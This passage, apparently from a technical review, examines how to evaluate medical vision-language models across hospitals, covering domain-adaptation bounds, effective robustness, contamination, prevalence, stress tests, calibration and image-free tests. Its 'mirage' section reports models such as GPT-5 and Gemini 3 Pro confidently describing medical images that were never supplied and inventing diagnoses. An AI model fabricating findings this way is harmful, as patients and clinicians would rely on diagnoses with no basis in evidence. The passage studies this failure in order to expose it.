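| d(S, T) | Twice the largest difference between S and T in how often two classifiers in H disagree | Unlabelled images from both, and knowledge of H |
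| λ | Lowest total error (error in S plus error in T) of any single classifier in H | Labelled images from both, and knowledge of H |

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in T. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in S. In S, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. If a tester estimates d from samples, the bound has an extra term, which grows with the complexity of H and shrinks as the samples get larger.

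Training a classifier to tell source images from target images gives an estimate of this kind of divergence. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart the domains are. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals misclassified 0.05% of NIH X-rays and 0.02% of Mount Sinai ones. For any class H that contains this network and the rule "always answer no", d is therefore at least 2 × (1 − 0.0007) = 1.9986, and its maximum is 2. The upper bound on the error at the new hospital is then at least ε_S(h) + 0.999 + λ, which is almost no restriction because an error rate can never exceed 1.

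Such looseness is typical. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes it to d being a worst case over every pair of classifiers in H, including pairs unrelated to the one in use. A classifier with a useless bound may still work well, but the theory cannot rule out failure.

The last term, λ, matters when hospitals label differently. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of images but would give different labels to 10% of them. Any classifier is then wrong about each of those images at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) states that there is no hope of successful adaptation if λ is large.

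Outsiders cannot compute any of the three terms on the right for a closed model, because they have no sample of the training data from which to measure ε_S(h) or d(S, T), and they do not know H. It is also unclear what ε_S(h) would mean for GPT-4V, which OpenAI did not build as a tumour classifier. Outsiders can still measure ε_T(h) directly by testing the model on labelled images from the new hospital, but the hospital then no longer needs the bound.

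### Effective robustness

A model can do well on shifted images just because it does well on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to separate this general accuracy from robustness. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images even though it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5.

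They defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. To find β, they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, stretched both axes with the function ln(a/(1 − a)), and fitted a straight line. Suppose the line predicts 68% on the shifted test for a model with 80% on the standard one, and 80% for a model with 90%. Then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −4. Across 204 models, most methods meant to improve robustness had little effect on ρ. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes raised it, though only by about one or two points on the most accurate models.

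The definition works only if there is a line to fit. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a close linear fit for many shifts. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, accuracy on images from those years predicted accuracy on later ones almost perfectly (R² = 0.984). Camelyon17 was an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on patches from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. So there is no reliable β for these slides, and a high score at familiar hospitals is a poor predictor of accuracy at a new one.

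Taori and colleagues also used only shifted tests whose labels people had checked thoroughly, so that an ideal classifier would do about equally well on the original and shifted tests. Medical datasets often don't meet this condition. If one hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and another does not, even a perfect reader of X-rays would lose accuracy when moving from one to the other.

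Effective robustness also depends on which test counts as standard. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. Each group had lower standard accuracy on the test that did not match its training data, so the line predicted lower accuracy for it on shifted images, and its actual accuracy looked better by comparison. When the team used both standard tests at once and fitted a plane instead of a line, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank.

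The original case for CLIP is weakened because Radford and colleagues measured its robustness against ImageNet accuracy, although zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled set. The problem is worse for Gemini or GPT-4V, since nobody outside the companies can draw a test set from the models' training data. A tester could use accuracy on household objects as the standard, but the resulting robustness figure would depend on that arbitrary choice.

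### Contamination as a problem of inference

Contamination makes a high score ambiguous, because the model may generalise to new hospitals or may have trained on the test images or very similar ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds between these two explanations after the test are

odds after = odds before × P(score | generalises) / P(score | contaminated)

If both explanations make a high score about equally likely, the fraction is close to 1 and the test hardly changes the odds. But contamination normally raises scores, so it cannot explain GPT-4V's near-chance score on Camelyon17.

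The best evidence on how much resemblance matters comes from open versions of CLIP, whose training images researchers can search and remove. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close counterpart in its training data, and up to 69% of sketches with a near-duplicate there. But sketches with near-duplicates might also be easier, so the team's retraining experiment is better evidence. When they retrained CLIP without the 8.3 million training images closest to the test sketches, accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, far above the roughly 14% expected from the line for ImageNet-trained models.

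That experiment left millions of other drawings in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 and distinguished sample contamination (copies of the test images) from domain contamination (other images in the same style). They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned 2023 training set were still drawings, paintings or similar. A CLIP model they trained only on photographs scored 17.8% on such images, while one trained on an equally large random sample of web images scored 39.6%. On photographs, the photograph-trained model did slightly better (39.7% against 37.0%). When the team replaced 13 million of its training photographs with drawings and paintings, accuracy on those styles rose to 40.8%.

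The two results are compatible, although the 2024 paper says that it directly challenges the earlier one. To do well on the test sketches, CLIP needed many drawings in its training data, but not copies of the sketches themselves. If the same is true of medical images, removing a benchmark's X-rays from the training data would not make its hospitals unfamiliar, because other X-rays from the same hospitals or scanners could remain. The size of that effect is unknown, because neither study tested medical images and a new scanner changes an image far less than turning a photograph into a sketch does.

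### How prevalence changes the meaning of a score

Even an uncontaminated test at a new hospital can mislead a clinic if the disease is rarer in the clinic than in the test. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Doctors who receive an alarm want to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who are really sick. If π is the prevalence,

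PPV = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half of the 1,000 patients in its test set are sick. It flags 450 of the sick patients and 50 of the healthy ones, so its PPV is 90%. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 2% are sick, it flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of those 116 alarms are real, so the PPV drops to about 15.5%, although the model's accuracy is still 90%.

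Differences this large do occur. At the pneumonia rates in the study by Zech and colleagues, the same hypothetical model would have a PPV of 82% at Mount Sinai, where prevalence was 34.2%, and 10% at the NIH, where it was 1.2%.

Benchmarks with equal numbers of sick and healthy cases are therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm would be right in practice. If a study reports sensitivity and specificity separately, a hospital can combine them with its own prevalence to estimate this. The result is only an estimate because sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals. For example, patients at a specialist hospital often have more advanced disease, which is usually easier to see.

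### Five hospitals and 450,000 patches

Camelyon17's 450,000 patches sound like enough for any statistical purpose. But they come from five hospitals, and for claims about new hospitals the sample size is five. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with variance σ_h², and that individual answers within a hospital add variance σ_p². Treating the patches within each hospital as independent, an estimate of average accuracy across all hospitals, from k hospitals and n patches split equally between them, has variance

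σ_h²/k + σ_p²/n

Adding patches shrinks the second part towards zero and does nothing to the first, which only more hospitals can reduce.

By the "rule of three" for rare errors, if a model makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. This is because a model with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n cases, and that chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. With no errors in 450,000 independent patches, the limit would be about 1 in 150,000.

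The same reasoning applies to hospitals, if the five tested are treated as a random sample and the model works acceptably at all of them. The approximation 3/n is poor for such a small n, but solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 exactly gives an upper limit of p = 0.45, where p is the share of hospitals at which the model fails. A model that fails at 45% of hospitals would still have a 5% chance of passing at all five. Lowering the limit to 5% would require passing at every hospital in a random sample of 59.

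The five hospitals are all Dutch, so they are not a random sample. Researchers often use just one of them as the new hospital. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) describes a test set of 85,054 patches from a single hospital, which the benchmark's designers chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. If a model scored 85% there, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. That margin applies only to patches like those from this hospital's ten slides, and doesn't measure how the score would differ at a second new hospital.

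Zhou and colleagues reported Gemini's zero-shot accuracy for each Camelyon17 hospital, and it ranged from 51.9% to 56.7%. One hospital contributed only 77 patches, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The figures are therefore consistent with no difference between hospitals, as one would expect from a model that is mostly guessing.

### Construct validity, and what an imperfect test can rule out

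Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. To call a model's accuracy on a benchmark's images "robustness to unfamiliar hospitals", a tester needs evidence that the hospitals were unfamiliar to the model, that its answers depended on signs of disease, and that the hospitals resemble those where people would use it. Testers lack evidence of unfamiliarity for closed models, and five Dutch hospitals provide weak evidence about hospitals in general. On this view, researchers should establish what a benchmark measures before they use its scores to rank models by robustness.

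Ruling a model out arguably takes much less evidence than showing that it is reliable. GPT-4V did no better than chance on lymph node patches, so that model with that prompt was unfit for the task. A clinic doesn't need to know whether the cause was unfamiliar stains, small images or a vague prompt. Results from one hospital are enough, because a model that fails there is not reliable at every hospital.

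This reply is right as long as a competent reader could have passed the test. Camelyon17 meets that condition, since trained classifiers do well on the same patches. The molecule datasets do not meet it in the form GPT-4V received them, because a reader cannot judge whether a molecule is "active" or "inactive" without knowing what it was supposed to act on. NIH-Chest may not meet it, since even trained systems do poorly on it. A failure is also evidence only about the setup that researchers tested, so GPT-4V's failure on Camelyon17 could not rule out the much better score that GPT-4o later achieved.

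## Stress tests that change the image, the question or the data source

A stress test changes one thing at a time, whereas hospitals differ in several ways at once. Researchers take a case, change something that should not affect the diagnosis, such as the brightness of the image or the wording of the question, and check whether the model's answer changes. They don't need to know anything about the model's training data, so the method also works on closed models.

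### Counting changed answers

Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's answers change. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. After a slight change in brightness, 10 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 70%, but the flip rate, the share of answers that changed, is 20%. The negative flip rate is the share of originally right answers that became wrong, here 10 out of 70, or about 14%.

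Recent general-purpose models still change some of their answers, or "flip", after small changes to an image. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, slightly changed the exposure of pictures that accompany science questions. GPT-5.5 was right on 93.2% of the originals and had a flip rate of 9.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 91.8% and had a flip rate of 21.7%. Since Claude was wrong on 8.2% of the originals, at least 13.5% of its answers must have changed from right to wrong.

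A model can give different answers to the same input. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the top five models answered 96% to 98% of easy, non-medical questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all four tries at each of four versions of a question. A careful stress test therefore repeats the unaltered case as a control, or at least reduces the randomness in the model's answers.

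*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers when the slices of a brain MRI scan are shown in reverse order, which removes no information. The models had to decide whether each of 90 patients had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, or a tumour that had spread from elsewhere. They could also answer "unsure". On contrast-enhanced scans, reversing the slices changed 5.6% of GPT-5.4's answers and 11.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On T2 scans, which use a different MRI setting and on which both models were less accurate, it changed 14.4% and 21.1%. With 90 patients, 5.6% is five people, so the gap between GPT and Gemini may be due to chance. MedGemma changed its answers much more often, at rates of 23.9% and 48.9%, and was even more sensitive to the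 order of the two diagnoses in the prompt.

### Chains of small changes

Between the scanner and the model, software processes an image several times. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, imitated three stages of this pipeline:

- Acquisition: smooth, uneven brightening or darkening across the image.
- Reconstruction and display: changes to the range of measured values that appears as black to white, to the contrast curve and to the number of grey levels.
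- Delivery: shrinking and re-enlarging the image, then compressing it.

For each image, a program searched for the settings that pushed the model's scores furthest towards the wrong answer. To keep the result plausible, the altered image had to stay close to the original on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The looser of the two limits required a similarity of at least 0.8, both across the whole image and within the body. If an altered image fell below the limit, the program blended it with the original until the similarity was high enough.

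The team tested four CLIP-type medical models on brain MRI, chest X-rays and abdominal CT, using 200 images of each type, half of which showed disease. The table shows percent accuracy on the chest X-rays at the looser limit, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Unaltered | Acquisition only | Display only | Delivery only | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 64.0 | 61.0 | 33.0 | 60.5 | 24.5 |
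| UniMed-CLIP | 58.5 | 56.5 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| BMC-CLIP | 50.5 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 32.5 |
| Rad-CLIP | 85.5 | 68.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 |

A chain of changes can expose failures that single changes miss because small effects add up. Suppose a CLIP-type model scores the disease caption 0.05 higher than the normal one for an X-ray of a sick patient, and each of three changes lowers this margin by 0.02. One or two changes would not alter the answer, but all three would bring the margin to −0.01, and the model would classify the patient as healthy.

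The argument is sound, but the CoDA column does not isolate the effect of chaining. Each image's CoDA result is the worst of seven combinations, three of which are the single stages, so CoDA benefits from more attempts as well as from chaining. In the study's breakdown by combination at the same limit, the full three-stage chain had the highest success rate for only one of the twelve pairings of model and scan type, and a single stage had the highest for six. Those rates appear to cover different images for each combination, so the comparison is rough.

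Rad-CLIP's fall from 85.5% to 28.0% is the most informative result, because that model performed well before the images were altered. BMC-CLIP's accuracy on the unaltered X-rays was no better than chance, and a search that keeps the worst outcome for each image can easily push such a model below 50% if its answers are unstable. On CT, where BMC-CLIP was also close to chance, the acquisition changes raised its accuracy from 54% to 63%, although the search was designed to lower it.

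Using a second model to check images may not be a reliable safeguard. Chen and colleagues asked several chat models whether each image looked like a technically genuine product of clinical imaging. GPT and Gemini models did fairly well on unaltered images but much worse on altered ones, where they made some errors with high confidence. The medical models MedGemma and Lingshu scored 0% on the altered images, the same score a program would get by approving every image.

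### Repairs

Chen and colleagues also proposed a repair that trains only one matrix, W, instead of the whole model. The image network splits a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, t, which the repair replaces with t + Wt. The training uses unaltered images and mild variations of them, and has three aims: to keep the diagnosis correct, to give two mildly altered versions of an image the same margin, and to keep the similarities between patches close to those in a more robust "teacher" model.

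The repair recovered some of the lost accuracy on all three scan types, and more with the teacher than without. A clear gap remained, especially on X-rays and CT. The test also favored the repaired model, because it used saved images whose settings the program had chosen to make the unrepaired model fail. A new search against the repaired model might find new failures.

Jung and colleagues tried a different repair. When a model's next-word prediction is uncertain, their method dampens the internal activity patterns associated with flipped answers. They tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B with medical images whose display range they had altered. It restored the original answer in 54.5% of the flipped cases, but it also changed about 20% of the answers to unaltered images. Whether the benefit outweighs this side effect depends on how common flips are.

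### The same model on different software

An answer can also change when the model and the image stay the same. Researchers often test a model on one processor with standard research software, while hospitals and companies run it on several processors with faster software. The two setups add the same numbers in a different order, and computers round after each step, so the totals can differ. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Such differences change the model's answer only when two answers have almost equal scores.

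Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, found that moving a medical language model from one processor to two changed its output for 25.5% of 48,622 ordinary written questions from medical exams. On another set of medical questions, it changed 45.8% of outputs. Some of those outputs may differ only in wording.

For images, the team searched for tiny changes, of at most 3% of the brightness range, that left the answer right in the research setup but made it wrong in the other. With two processors, the search succeeded for 33% of images when Qwen3-VL-8B ran on the serving program DeepSpeed, and for 81% when it ran on another, vLLM. Across all the chat models and setups, success ranged from 32% to 98%. These figures show that, for many images, a tiny change can make the answer depend on the software, but they don't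 measure how often the setups disagree on unaltered clinical images.

Running the most sensitive parts of each model at higher numerical precision cut the average success rate from 56% to 21%, though for Qwen2.5-VL on vLLM it fell only from 93% to 86%. A hospital should therefore test a model on the software that will run it. This is hard with a closed model because its developer can change the software without telling anyone.

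### Reports that override the X-ray

In a clinic, a model often receives an image together with text from the patient's record. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They used 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and asked models whether each patient was normal or had one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. Half of the patients were normal. They then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite label.

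| Model | Matching pair | Text swapped | X-ray swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

For the last column, the researchers swapped the X-ray but still counted the original label as correct, so a high score there means the model relied on the text rather than the new image.

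GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro performed almost exactly as if they had used only the text and not the X-ray. A model that used only the text and had 83% accuracy would fall to 17% when the text came from a patient with the opposite label, and would stay at 83% when only the X-ray changed. The actual scores were within one percentage point of these figures.

Restrepo and colleagues report negative flip rates of 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.62 for GPT-5 after the text swap. Both rates are too low to be consistent with the paper's formula and reported accuracies. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so at least (0.83 − 0.17)/0.83, or 80%, of its originally right answers must have become wrong. The minimum for GPT-5 is 78%. The override was therefore probably stronger than the published rates suggest.

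Following the text may be reasonable, however. Gemini 3 Pro was right 68% of the time from the image alone and 83% from the text alone. If the errors are independent, the odds that the text is right when the two conflict are (0.83/0.17) ÷ (0.68/0.32), or about 2.3 to 1. The dataset's labels also come from software that read the radiologists' reports, which favours any model that relies on written findings. But prompting the models to put the image first made no meaningful difference, so a hospital could not count on them to notice a report filed under the wrong patient, one of the errors a second reader ought to catch.

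The same study added up to five older reports to the record, including reports on a brain MRI, a knee X-ray and a wrist ultrasound. GPT-5 wrote them to suggest the opposite of what the current X-ray showed. With all five added, the leading models lost little accuracy (GPT-5 fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85), but MedGemma 1.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and LLaVA 1.5 from 0.79 to 0.66. Not all of the decline reflects distraction by irrelevant text, because one of the five reports was on an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one, and a doctor might reasonably give it some weight.

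### Rewording the question

A model should give the same answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this in *PSF-Med* with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from Boston, Spain and Vietnam, and more than 92,000 rewordings. The flip rate, which is how often rewording a question changed the answer, ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models. On the 500 questions that caused the most trouble, the flip rate on the Boston images was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

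Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers. Rewordings such as changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" had the largest effect, altering 25% to 35% of answers. Some of those different answers may be defensible, since "any sign" can suggest a lower threshold, although another AI model had checked that the two questions in each pair meant the same.

Several models were also more sensitive to wording on images from outside Boston. MedGemma-27B's flip rate was 10.6% on the Boston images, 17.8% on the Spanish ones and 12.4% on the Vietnamese ones. Sensitivity to wording can therefore depend on the hospital, and the results of testing prompts at one hospital may not hold at another.

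A low flip rate can be misleading, because a program that answers "yes" to everything never flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B flipped less often than a smaller MedGemma model, but it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when they replaced the X-ray with a blank image. Flip rates mean little unless researchers also check that the answer changes when the disease in the image changes.

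### Confidence at a new hospital

A clinic might let a model handle the cases it is sure about and send the rest to a doctor. This is safe only if the stated confidence is calibrated, and the usual measure of that is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N predictions into bins by confidence. If bin b contains n_b predictions with average confidence conf_b, and a share acc_b of them is right, then

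ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, but it is right on only 45, or 75%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60%, and it is right on 26, or 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, or 11%. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but a model with that score is not necessarily useful. For example, a model that guesses between two equally common diagnoses, always with 50% confidence, has an ECE of about zero.

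Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, measured ECE for CLIP and several medical models of the same type on nine datasets of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue images. They adapted each model to one dataset with a few labelled examples, applied various calibration methods and tested it on datasets from other sources. One typical method, temperature scaling, divides a model's scores by a single constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on held-out data.

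Calibration usually got worse on the external data. With no calibration method, the ECE of a CLIP model on retinal photographs rose from 4.4% to 33.7%. More surprisingly, knowing which calibration method worked best on the familiar data didn't help in picking the best one for a new source. The team ranked seven methods on the familiar data and again on the external data, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. A τ of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. The average τ across 30 comparisons was −0.06. The median was −0.048, which corresponds to 10 pairs in the same order and 11 reversed.

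None of the 30 correlations was significantly positive, but this alone is weak evidence because, with only seven methods to rank, τ has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. The average correlation, which was near zero, is more convincing. Two other measures of calibration error gave somewhat more stable rankings among the retinal datasets, so the result depends partly on the measure.

The team's own training method, which widens the gap between the score of the right class and the scores of the others, had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar data but in only 4 of 12 on external data. For QuiltNet, a pathology model that the team adapted to retinal photographs, the method lowered the ECE from 3.5% to 2.4% on familiar data but raised it from 15.4% to 23.7% on external data.

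Such reversals can happen because a calibration method fits confidence to a model's accuracy on familiar cases. If the model is less accurate at a new hospital but its confidence scores stay high, it becomes overconfident, and a method that had raised its confidence makes this worse. A hospital therefore needs its own labelled cases to check calibration, even if the developer has already checked it elsewhere.

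MVC-Bench is a less controlled stress test than the others, because switching datasets changes the cameras, patients and disease rates all at once. It also covers only models that score captions, so it doesn't show whether the confidence that GPT or Gemini states in words follows the same pattern. Some entries look unreliable, because in three pairs of models, both models have the same accuracy and ECE on familiar data for one method, to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

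### Are the changes realistic?

The main objection to stress tests is that the changes are artificial. A model could fail on blurred or brightened images and still work on images from a real hospital's scanner, or the reverse. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should measure robustness on differences that already exist in medical data, such as a new type of scan or a new group of patients. They also argued that scoring should compare the meaning of answers, because word-matching scores barely distinguish a sentence from its negation, and that every study should include a baseline without images. On one dataset, a model trained without images answered 72% of the closed questions correctly.

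In one experiment, researchers trained a medical version of LLaVA on questions about CT and MRI scans, then tested it on X-rays and on CT and MRI scans with added blur, noise and brightness changes. The model kept a smaller share of its accuracy on the X-rays than on the scans with medium-strength corruption. This shows that a model can withstand artificial corruption and still fail on a real shift. But moving from CT to X-ray is a far bigger change than moving between two hospitals' X-ray machines, so the experiment doesn't show that artificial corruption understates the differences between hospitals.

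Tests that use real shifts can also give misleading results. When Kahl and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays of men and tested them on women, or trained on older patients and tested on younger ones, accuracy did not fall. But the models answered only about 61% of closed questions correctly to begin with, and the team doubted that the result would hold for better models.

A more serious version of the objection is that an invented change may alter the correct answer. CoDA's similarity limit applies to the whole image and to the body as a whole, so an image could meet it and still lose a small lung nodule to compression. "Normal" would then be a reasonable reading. Radiologists who don't know which images were altered would need to confirm that they can still make the diagnosis.

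Rescanning offers a way around both versions. *SCORPION* (2025), a dataset from the Korean company Lunit, contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. The change in the image is real and the tissue is the same, so any difference in a model's output comes from the scanning. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that foundation models for pathology gave different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. Running GPT or Gemini on such slides would be a better test than recolouring images by computer. Most X-rays can't be repeated this way, because patients shouldn't be exposed to extra radiation for a benchmark.

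Defenders of invented changes can also point out that many of them happen in routine practice. Radiologists adjust the display range all day, hospital systems compress images, and reports sometimes end up in the wrong file. A single clear failure is a counterexample to the claim that a model is reliable under such conditions, however the researchers found it.

A counterexample does not measure how often a model fails. The failure rate in a clinic is the frequency of each kind of change multiplied by how often the model fails under it, summed over all kinds of change. Stress tests address only how often the model fails under a change, and tests that search for failures overestimate it. For example, if a random setting of brightness and compression has a 2% chance of changing a model's answer, a search that tries 100 independent settings will find a failure for about 87% of images (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰),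 even though the rate in a clinic would be much closer to 2%.

Estimating how many patients a change would affect requires hospital data on how often that change occurs. None of these studies recorded this for the changes they tested, so their flip rates can't yet be converted into a number of affected patients. For example, if 1 in 50 T2 scans arrived with its slices in reverse order, GPT-5.4, which has a flip rate of 14.4% on such scans, would change its answer on about 0.3% of all T2 scans.

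## Tests that take the image away

Removing the image is simpler than altering it. If a model answers nearly as many questions correctly without the X-rays as with them, its score is weak evidence of how well it reads X-rays. The same questions are then a poor test of distribution shift, because a new scanner changes only the images. A model that ignored the images would get the same score with any scanner and appear robust.

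Partial reliance on text can also hide a loss. Suppose a model scores 80% at one hospital and 75% at another, and would score 65% at either without the images. Its accuracy falls by only 5 points, but the images add 15 points at the first hospital and 10 at the second, so their contribution falls by a third.

Guessing the answer without the image is easiest when a benchmark's questions vary, because a question may mention details, such as the patient's age and symptoms, that narrow down the answer. Han and colleagues asked the same question about every image, so without the image a model could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

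### Descriptions of images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. An answer counted as a mirage if it described the missing image without expressing any uncertainty.

The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Most produced them 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. When asked about an MRI scan, Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke in the left half of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with supporting details.

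The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-5 graded the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage unless GPT-5 flagged it as uncertain or as mentioning a missing image, so a refusal for some other reason would also count. The team also tested the models through their APIs. The companies' consumer apps reported missing images more often, but that difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Hospital software could easily add such a line, and a failed upload might then produce a diagnosis instead of an error message.

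Asadi and colleagues tested which diagnoses models invent by asking Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing image, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a mole. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease than gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma came up often. This is evidence of a bias towards disease in one model, and the prompt's request for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged it. In another of the team's examples, GPT-5 invented a chest X-ray with no abnormalities.

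A wrong image can have the same effect on a model's answer as a missing one. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the open model InternVL3-38B answered that a mass came from the pituitary gland whether it was given the right image, an unrelated image or a blank one.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and defined

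mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD (yes-or-no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy), and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine).

The mirage score makes models look more dependent on text than they are, because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. A model that read every image perfectly would score 100% on balanced yes-or-no questions with images and about 50% without them, so its mirage score would be 50%. If its accuracy with images were 65%, its mirage score would be 77%, even if it had learned nothing from the text.

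A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, *g*, from both figures: (accuracy without images − *g*) / (accuracy with images − *g*). The paper gives enough detail to calculate this for three of the models on the two medical benchmarks with five options per question, where *g* is 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
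|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy, which is a serious problem for anyone using these benchmarks to measure image reading. Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On both benchmarks, it gained more accuracy from the images than it had without them. This contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy without images was the larger part for every model and benchmark.

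The prompts in the main experiment named the datasets, which may also have raised the image-free scores. In a separate experiment without images, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate when the prompt named the dataset. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models have learned the structure of public datasets or have seen leaked test questions. A hospital that sent similar questions without naming a dataset would probably see lower image-free accuracy.

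### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Qwen2.5-3B is a small language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that cannot take images. The team fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from four US health systems. On a held-out test, the fine-tuned model beat all the general-purpose models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

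Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B about nine months before ReXVQA came out, so its original training data probably didn't contain the test. The model must have learned from the wording of the questions and options. For example, if correct options tended to be more specific than wrong ones, a model could learn to pick the most specific option.

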